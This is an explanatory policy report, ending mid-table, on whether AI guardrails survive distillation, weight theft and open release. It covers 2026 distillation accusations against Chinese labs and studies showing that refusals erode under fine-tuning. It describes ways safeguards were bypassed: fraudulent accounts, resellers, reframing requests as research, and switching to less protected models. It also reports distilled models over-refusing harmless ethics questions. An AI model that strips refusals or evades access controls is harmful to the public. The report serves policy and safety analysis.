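# Enforcing AI Safety Guardrails Across Borders After a Model's Capabilities Are Copied

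## What are a model's guardrails, and who enforces them?

Guardrails are the measures that stop an AI model from helping with seriously harmful requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon or attacking a company's network. Training builds some of these measures into the model itself. Others run on the servers of the company that hosts the model or are part of the terms that customers accept. Developers and governments often call these measures "safeguards".

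Suppose a user asks Claude, the model of the US company Anthropic, how to make a virus spread more easily, and Claude refuses. A second company, in another country, opens a few thousand accounts under false names, sends Claude a million questions about programming and mathematics, and trains its own model on the answers. The new model reasons much better than its predecessor, and not only about code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the company's own research, in which a model trained this way could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even though the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The second company's model might therefore be able to answer the question about the virus that Claude refused.

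Whether the copied model refuses depends on what it learned from the original model's answers, what safeguards the second company chose to add, and whether anyone with authority over that company requires any. Anthropic cannot see the question, filter the reply or ban the person who asked.

### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can also change its behavior by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used and at a small fraction of the cost. Most fine-tuning is benign. For example, a company might want a model to draft contracts better or to handle a language its developer neglected.

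The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through a chat page or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training process, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, or Zhipu. The framework also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Publishing still has benefits, because outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises, and countries that will never build a leading model can adapt one.

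### Where each kind of guardrail resides

Trained-in guardrails are stored in a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the main training method, in which people rate a model's outputs and the weights are adjusted to favour the kind of output they rated well. Developers then collect jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the model's refusals, and train the model to resist them. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The group Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, and published the results in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. When the testers kept a request's technical content the same and changed only the stated reason, from a harmful purpose to research, the share of requests that the models fulfilled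 rose from 17 to 42 percent.

A refusal trained into a model works without anyone monitoring the user, and it goes wherever the weights go. But anyone who holds the weights can train it out. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. Even customers without the weights may be able to remove refusals, since some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models. Tech Against Terrorism's sample included two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of the harmful requests. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked another such model, an open-weight Chinese one, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

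System-level guardrails run on the servers of whoever hosts the model. Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show how separate these guardrails can be from the model's weights. Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted security organisations, are the same underlying model. The difference is in the classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect the traffic. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered this switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the company kept the arrangement for the next version in September, with one model "in two forms with different levels of safeguards".

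Only the host can switch these guardrails off, and Anthropic does so selectively. It planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology classifiers but with the cyber classifiers still running. The host enforces the guardrails continuously by filtering each request, keeping records (30 days of traffic for models of this class), looking for patterns across accounts and banning users. It can also withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic temporarily did with both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These measures are imperfect. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial.

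All of this also assumes a single operator. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, a government worried about a closed model has leverage because the model "runs in one place, under one operator". A thief who took the weights behind Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5, with whatever refusals training had left in it but no classifier. So the more a developer relies on classifiers, the less protection remains in a copied model.

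Contractual guardrails are promises, such as a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with a model, or regional limits on who may become a customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Every major provider also forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs, as Jared Dunnmon observes in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Heist* (2026). That last rule matters because it tries to keep the capabilities where the other guardrails work, though it does not itself stop a harmful answer.

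The developer can waive these terms. Customers cannot, but they can lie to get around them, and Anthropic accuses several Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade its regional limit. The developer enforces the terms first through identity checks and account bans, then through the courts. War on the Rocks notes that breach of a user agreement is usually a civil matter, which it distinguishes from a fraudulent scheme to gain access. The developer therefore has to identify the defendant and find a court with power over it. The contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so downloading the second company's model does not bind anyone to Anthropic's terms.

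### The routes by which capabilities leave

Capabilities can leave a developer's control in three ways:

- Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and the practice is unauthorised only when it goes against the teacher's terms or access limits.
- Theft of weights is the copying of the file itself without the developer's permission.
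- Open release is the developer's own decision to publish the file.

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a network. A distiller sends prompts to the teacher model and keeps the replies, but never sees the teacher's weights, which affects what can carry over to the copy. News coverage tends to conflate distillation with theft. For example, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks to extract models.

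| Does the guardrail survive? | Distillation | Theft of weights | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in | In part: the student may pick up some refusals from the teacher's answers | Yes, until the thief trains them out | Yes, until someone who downloads the model trains them out |
| System-level | No | No | No |
| Contractual | Only against the account holder, if the developer can identify it | No: the thief agreed to nothing | On paper: a licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see breaches |

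The "no" across the middle row means that the original developer's filters and bans don't carry over to the copy. A new host can always install its own. Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to turn them on.

The "In part" entry is the least certain. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers made teacher models refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and students trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of this behaviour. Such refusals are unusual, and ordinary ones may transfer better. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found mixed results for other kinds of cautious behaviour: distilled models stayed fairly close to their baseline on toxic language and leaked less private information, but produced stereotypes about twice as often.

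The protection in the two entries that begin "yes, until" is weaker than it looks. Tse and colleagues point out that one competent team can strip a model of its guardrails and publish the result, so people with no technical skill do not have to remove anything themselves. They also note that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That barrier protects against a lone individual with a laptop but does little against a company that hosts a stripped model and sells accounts.

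### The view that nobody enforces guardrails on the receiving side

"Receiving side" here means the organisation that acquires the capabilities (the copier), the state with authority over it, and those who host or use the resulting model. During 2026, some people in Washington and the American AI industry came to believe that nobody enforces guardrails on capabilities once they reach the receiving side.

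In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It wrote that models built this way "are unlikely to retain those safeguards" and, more flatly in the same announcement, that they "lack necessary safeguards". By September it was writing that its safeguards "do not transfer" to an unauthorised lab's model. The wording became more certain, but the evidence presented with it was about the capabilities distilled models gain, not the requests they refuse. Just Security is more careful, writing that if a lab publishes a distilled model, the original guardrails "do not necessarily transfer".

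On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, about distillation campaigns. Its director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that these campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Kratsios describes a deliberate act, whereas the loss Anthropic describes could happen through neglect, since a lab that collects answers about code may never collect many refusals. Testing the student's refusals could confirm that they are missing, but not which account is right.

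In May Dunnmon argued that many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that distil American systems on an industrial scale, and that these models now run on laptops and phones "without a centralized provider". A model run this way has no host to filter its inputs or outputs. Dunnmon also observes that contracts and legal norms hold American firms back from distilling models in the same way, which suggests that contractual guardrails mostly bind companies that American courts can easily reach.

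Put together, the view makes three claims:

1. The guardrails do not travel with the copied capabilities.
2. The receiving side adds none of its own.
3. No outsider can make it add any.

People tend to make these claims together, but each needs its own evidence, since any of them could be false while the others hold. When a student model refuses a dangerous request, it may have learned to do so from the teacher's answers, or the copier may have trained it to refuse afterwards, and the refusal alone does not show which. This difficulty arises in practice in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, where Claude was one of the two safest models and a model from MiniMax, one of the labs that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, came close behind. That result casts doubt on the view as a whole, but it does not show whether the problem lies in the inheritance claim or the claim about the receiving side.

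Early signs conflict on whether labs that receive copied capabilities add guardrails. Z.AI, another lab that Anthropic accuses of copying, co-wrote a framework that would suspend the release of any model crossing certain danger lines. According to the framework, Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. But UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while a provider was still hosting it, and found that its guardrails did nothing to stop it from attempting to develop software exploits.

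The claim about outsiders is partly about jurisdiction. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says the enforcement problem lies with "offshore facilities and AI companies and customers outside of US jurisdiction". But MacCarthy still thinks something can be done, because people usually get open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues instead that a ban would stop only law-abiding American users, because published weights spread around the world in minutes.

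Both are arguing about whether a government can keep a dangerous model away from people, which is not quite the same as getting a guardrail put into it. The White House memorandum also omits this step. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists its four commitments, which are to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices against distillation and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. All four address copying, and none would require a copier to make its model refuse anything. MacCarthy's own proposal comes closer, since it would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. A foreign lab would then have a commercial reason to add guardrails, at least to the version it sells there.

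## How do a model's capabilities leave its developer's control?

Almost all the accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which is the most laborious way to copy a model. The distiller gets only text, so to reproduce the model's capabilities it must train its own model on that text, which takes chips and engineers.

### From prompts to a trained student

Training a large model has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns language and facts by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection that includes much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by having it imitate good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by giving it hard problems and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). A stronger model's outputs are useful in both phases, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American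 Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software. It starts with thousands of prompts, each containing a broken program and a request to fix it. The lab can write these prompts itself or generate them with the teacher model. The prompts determine which of the teacher's abilities and refusals appear in its answers.

The lab then collects the answers as worked examples of the skill. Reasoning traces are more useful than answers alone. An answer might be a single changed line of code, while the trace shows how the model found that line, including the guesses it dropped. Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several Chinese labs had tried hard to recover Claude's.

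The teacher model's guardrails also limit what a lab can collect. Anthropic says that Zhipu, or Z.AI, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. If that account is right, one developer's safeguards do little to contain a skill that a competitor's less protected model also has.

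Even a very large collection of answers records little of what the teacher computes. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a company distilling its own model can train the student on those probabilities or on the teacher's internal activations. An outsider usually sees only the chosen token. If the teacher gave "list" a 60 percent chance and "array" 30 percent, the company can train the student on both numbers, while an outsider sees only "list" and has to collect many more examples to learn that "array" was also a likely choice.

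The lab then cleans the data by removing duplicates, errors and useless answers, and it can have the teacher do this work as well. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June 2026 to Zhipu, and says most of them were used to clean text Zhipu had already harvested. When the teacher does the cleaning, its judgement of which examples are good passes to the student. Cleaning may also remove refusals unintentionally, since a filter that checks for working code will probably discard "I can't help with that" as a failed answer.

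In supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts the teacher's answer to each prompt, one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.3 if the student gave that token a 10 percent chance and 0.1 if it gave it 90 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. The student learns recurring patterns in the text, such as the teacher's methods, its tone and any refusals that remain after the data is cleaned. It does not directly receive knowledge the teacher never wrote down, but Anthropic's research on biological and cyber tasks suggests that better reasoning can help it with subjects the prompts didn't cover.

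In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own solutions, and a lab can use the teacher to score them rather than to supply text to imitate. A calculator can check a sum, but some tasks need a very capable judge. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers using grading rubrics. The student learns to satisfy the teacher's judgement on criteria that the copier wrote, so a rubric about code quality doesn't reward caution about viruses.

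A copier can also use the teacher model to build refusals of its own choosing. In the same campaign, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid topics that China censors. A distilled model may therefore lack a particular guardrail even though the copier had the means to add it.

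### Where the access comes from

Since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the labs it accuses mostly got access through resellers, called "transfer stations". They obtain accounts with American providers, often fraudulently, and sell access to customers the providers would turn away. CNAS found them operating openly on Chinese shopping platforms, where the leading Claude reseller had logged more than 50,000 transactions. Many of the customers are ordinary developers and researchers who want a better coding assistant. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, cautions that the existence of a reseller doesn't prove that every customer is distilling.

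Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations and sell them. A lab can therefore get Claude's answers without prompting Claude, and Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime did this by buying transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, so Anthropic concluded that it was meant to gather training data.

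Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers the replies as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of much the same. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic judges to have links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. During the forwarding, these users were subject to Anthropic's filters and monitoring without knowing it.

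### The accusations and their numbers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published a disclosure about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each roughly one request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported further campaigns, which it attributed to seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
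|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

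The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. Ranking the labs by these totals would be a mistake because the counts cover very different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average over 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's 23 million over three months average about 250,000. No one can tell how much of the growth since February came from more distillation, because Anthropic was also getting better at detecting it.

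The figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba is much higher than an earlier one. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That count ran from 22 April to 5 June and the later one from May to July, so adding them would count about five weeks twice. They could both be right if the campaign grew. The first count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Reaching 151 million by the end of July would have required between 2.2 and 2.7 million a day from 6 June onwards, and Anthropic says that daily traffic peaked at nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. The June letter referred to almost 25,000, whereas the September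 report describes two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000 and the second of unstated size.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added their own accusations in a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun, and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. Anthropic had described labs taking particular skills, but the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost.

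Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 came out that May, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so none of these could have been used to train the original R1, and the last two fall outside the agencies' own dates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have been used. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have had some of those versions in mind, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs requires no fake accounts and breaks no access limit. The list is therefore poor evidence of which models were used to train which, though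 these problems do not show that the central allegation is false.

Besides Anthropic and the agencies, OpenAI and academic researchers have made accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and get round the company's access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Academic researchers have implicated Moonshot and Z.AI in obtaining hidden reasoning from American models, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

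### How much text is 151 million exchanges?

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or the length of a long article to that of a short book. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, 151 million of them would contain roughly 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

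For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning. The Alibaba figure would be at least 200 times as large.

That is a rough number, and probably a poor guide to how much training data Alibaba got. The top of Lambert's range is nearly three times the bottom, and the range describes three other labs' traffic. A request to grade an answer may need a few hundred tokens, and a long programming session hundreds of thousands. Each new request in a long session usually includes the earlier conversation, so a total that includes the input counts the same text many times. Alibaba would also have discarded a lot of the text during cleaning. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal tools for developing models, so some of the traffic was never meant as training text.

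Averages can also overstate how much one lab took. CNAS argues that the February total, even divided among the three labs, exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 20 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. But DeepSeek's share was only 150,000 exchanges, which at Lambert's rate is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. On the February evidence alone, the case that DeepSeek depended on Claude was weak. The July count of 12.1 million exchanges makes it much stronger, but only for later models.

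### What the accused say

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the day after the advisory. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson said that treating distillation as an attack was a double standard, and that China would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

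The ministry is right that distillation is common. OpenAI sells tools for it, and Anthropic called it legitimate in the same announcement that accused the three labs. But the complaint is about unauthorised distillation, and the ministry's defence of the technique does not address false identities or stolen payment cards. Its July counter-charge that American firms distil Chinese models does not address them either. Many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that permit distillation.

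The ministry's stronger argument is that the claims are unproven. *Global Times* complained that the agencies had offered no evidence. Anthropic has described its evidence, including network addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot check the match because only Anthropic holds the necessary records. The agreement between several accusers lends the claims some support, but less than it might, because the public does not know how far the agencies relied on the companies' own reports.

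The labs have said less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June and had not responded to *Global Times* by the time Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

On 22 July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable was publicly released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several AI experts also called the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

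Xian's timeline is good evidence that Moonshot did not build K3 on Fable from the start. It does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in the last stages of training, which can be quick. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Fable had also been briefly available in June, before American export restrictions led Anthropic to switch it off. But Anthropic's own September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable, so it gives little support to the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3.

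### Why outsiders cannot measure the gain

Even a complete log of Alibaba's requests would not show how much those requests had improved its Qwen models. The proper test, as CNAS explains, would be to train the same model twice under otherwise identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the rest of its training data, and the distilled data is scattered across several companies' records. A full-scale run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

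Smaller experiments show that distillation works. Epoch AI compared publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected. But these experiments cannot establish how much distillation added to a particular Chinese model, because its developers also had their own data, ideas and engineers.

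Benchmark scores also cannot settle how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding and lag on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding skill is easier to distil, or because Chinese labs spent their limited computing power on skills that sell. CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

Timing is no more conclusive. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. So the gap was smallest before nearly all the exchanges Anthropic has counted, and it grew during a year in which the agencies say distillation was under way on an industrial scale. Perhaps the American labs sped up, and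 the gap would have grown further without distillation. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

CNAS infers the value of distillation from the firms' behaviour. It argues that they operate in a brutally competitive market, so putting this much effort into something of little value would be a "remarkable strategic error". It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that the labs find distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether distillation saves them three months or two years. If a lab would soon have reached a dangerous capability by itself, stopping the copying only delays the point at which safety depends on that lab's own guardrails.

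### What stolen or published weights add

Anthropic's disclosures and the agencies' advisory concern copying a model through its outputs, not stealing its weights. Theft would give the copier far more, because a student model learns only what its training data brings out, whereas the weights contain every capability of the original, including those nobody has thought to ask about. A thief would not have to train a student and would need only enough chips to run the stolen model. The thief could also read the token probabilities, which a distiller never sees, and use them to train smaller models by the richer methods that developers use on their own models.

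Distillation has some advantages over stealing a model's weights. Stolen weights become outdated, while a distiller can switch to a better model the day it is released, or learn from several companies' models at once. American developers have invested heavily in cybersecurity and staff screening to protect their weights, but CNAS points out that distillation bypasses these protections because the copier can get what it wants through the developer's ordinary product.

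An open release lawfully gives everyone the same file that a thief would get. Recipients can run the model openly on rented servers, publish improved versions and ask one another for help, none of which a thief could safely do. They usually also get a licence and some documentation. Before the release, the developer can test the model and decide which capabilities and refusals to leave in it, a chance it doesn't get with theft or distillation.

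Capabilities can also pass through more than one of these routes in turn. Several of the labs that Anthropic accuses publish their models' weights, and CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model. Those other labs have not bought access from a reseller or agreed to Anthropic's terms, and they have no account for Anthropic to ban.

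## Do guardrails travel with copied capabilities?

Stolen or published weights contain whatever refusals the developer trained into them. In distillation, the student model learns only from text the original model produced, so it can acquire a guardrail only if that guardrail affected the text.

System-level guardrails leave almost no trace in the outputs a distiller collects. When a classifier blocks a question about a toxin, the distiller receives an error message or an answer from a weaker model. The reply doesn't include the classifier's weights or the score it gave the question. Account bans leave even less of a trace, because they don't change the answers the account has already collected. A distiller could save the blocked questions and train a filter on them, but that filter would be a new guardrail that the distiller had to build.

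A student model can learn the teacher's trained-in refusals because they appear in the teacher's outputs. But the copier has to ask questions the teacher refuses to answer and keep those refusals in the training data. A lab that only wants its model to program better has little reason to do either.

### How refusals disappear from a dataset

Suppose a lab sends a teacher model one million prompts about programming and mathematics. The teacher refuses 2,000 of them, mostly because they look like attempts at hacking. The lab then runs every program and discards the answers that fail, including 1,500 refusals. Its duplicate filter removes another 440 refusals because they tend to repeat the same few phrases. This leaves 800,000 answers, of which 60 are refusals.

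Refusals make up about one answer in 13,000, and their weight in training is smaller still because the training penalty adds up over tokens. If a refusal averages 50 tokens and a worked answer 2,000, refusals account for 3,000 tokens out of 1.6 billion, or about one in 530,000. The student has now been trained on nearly 800,000 requests that the teacher answered, which may weaken any refusals it learned earlier, even though nobody at this lab decided to remove a guardrail.

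The example also suggests why a copied model picks up capabilities more readily than refusals. Almost all of the teacher's answers show its reasoning, but its refusals appear only when someone asks for something it won't provide.

### Lost, removed or never added

People who say that copied models have no guardrails may mean that the guardrails were lost by accident, that the copier removed them on purpose, or that the copier never added any. A finished model that answers a dangerous question is consistent with all three claims, so each one needs further evidence.

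To show that distillation removed a guardrail, someone has to test the student model just before and just after the training. Usually only the copier has both versions. Without the earlier one, an outsider cannot tell whether the model lost its refusals or never had any.

Proving that a lab deliberately removed guardrails requires evidence of intent, such as harmful examples in the training set or staff messages explaining why a filter deletes refusals. The filter alone would prove little, because a lab might use one to stop its model from refusing harmless questions. The White House memorandum, as quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, says only that distillation campaigns "allow" foreign actors to "deliberately strip" protections, which could be true even if no lab had done so. Anthropic has seen many of the accused labs' prompts, including requests to clean training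 data, but in its September report it does not accuse any lab of filtering out refusals.

The copier's training records would be the best evidence for testing the claim that it never added guardrails after copying the capabilities. They would show whether its training included a safety stage. Outsiders can also probe a hosted model for filters, but not a model that someone runs privately.

Which remedies might help depends on why a model lost its refusals. A lab that lost them through careless data cleaning could restore some if it wanted to, but a lab that removed them on purpose would probably remove them again.

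### When the student sees no refusals

An experiment in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) closely resembles the case of the invented lab. Jahan and Sun trained a general-purpose model, Llama 3 8B (the student), on a medical model's (the teacher's) answers to 25,000 harmless questions. They then gave 50 harmful prompts to the student, the teacher and a copy of Llama that hadn't been trained on those answers. The student gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of the prompts, the teacher to 66 percent and the copy without the extra training to 46 percent.

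The student therefore ended up less safe than either model it came from. But the test used only 50 prompts, and an automated system graded the answers. The teacher is also an odd choice for studying whether guardrails transfer, because it gives unsafe answers to two-thirds of harmful prompts and so has few guardrails to pass on. The student may have learned some of the teacher's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

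In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) paired a larger teacher model with a smaller student from each of three families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All the models had already had safety training. The researchers trained each student on a standard set of harmless instructions, giving equal weight to reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities. The students therefore had more information than an outside distiller usually gets.

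On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama student's failure rate rose from 12 to 40 percent and the Qwen student's from 18 to 31 percent. On SORRY-Bench, another such set, the Gemma student's failure rate rose from 16 to 51 percent.

The researchers also trained the students on the reference answers alone, without a teacher. Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench then rose to 53 percent and Qwen's on HarmBench to 32 percent, slightly more than with a teacher. For those two models, further training on harmless text seems enough to explain the damage. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. Only the Llama student did much worse with a teacher than without (40 against 23 percent).

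The results depended heavily on the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's in a chat model's text. When the researchers left these markers out during training, Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 3 points instead of 35. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format of the student's training text, but their own follow-up complicates that explanation. The Llama student's failure rate on HarmBench rose by only about 1 point when the student had the markers and its teacher did not, compared with nearly 28 points when both had them. Whatever the cause, a formatting choice that most engineers would consider trivial can determine whether refusals survive, so losing them by accident is quite plausible.

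Refusing harmful requests is also only one kind of caution, and distillation can affect other kinds differently. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares models distilled from a stronger reasoning model with ordinary chat models of the same family:

| Behaviour | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
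| Leaks of private data when the prompt encourages them | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Safety score on adversarial harmful prompts (higher is better) | 80% | 20% |

So the distilled models were more careful with private data and far too reluctant to judge simple moral questions, but much worse at resisting harmful requests. Saying that distillation makes models "less safe" would hide most of this. The comparison also uses the chat model as the student's starting point. If the distillers actually started from a version without refusal training, part of the fall from 80 to 20 percent reflects training the student never had.

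### When the student sees the teacher's refusals

If copied models are less safe because their training data lacks refusals, adding refusals should help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models on its safe responses. They then tested these students on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of those prompts.

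| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
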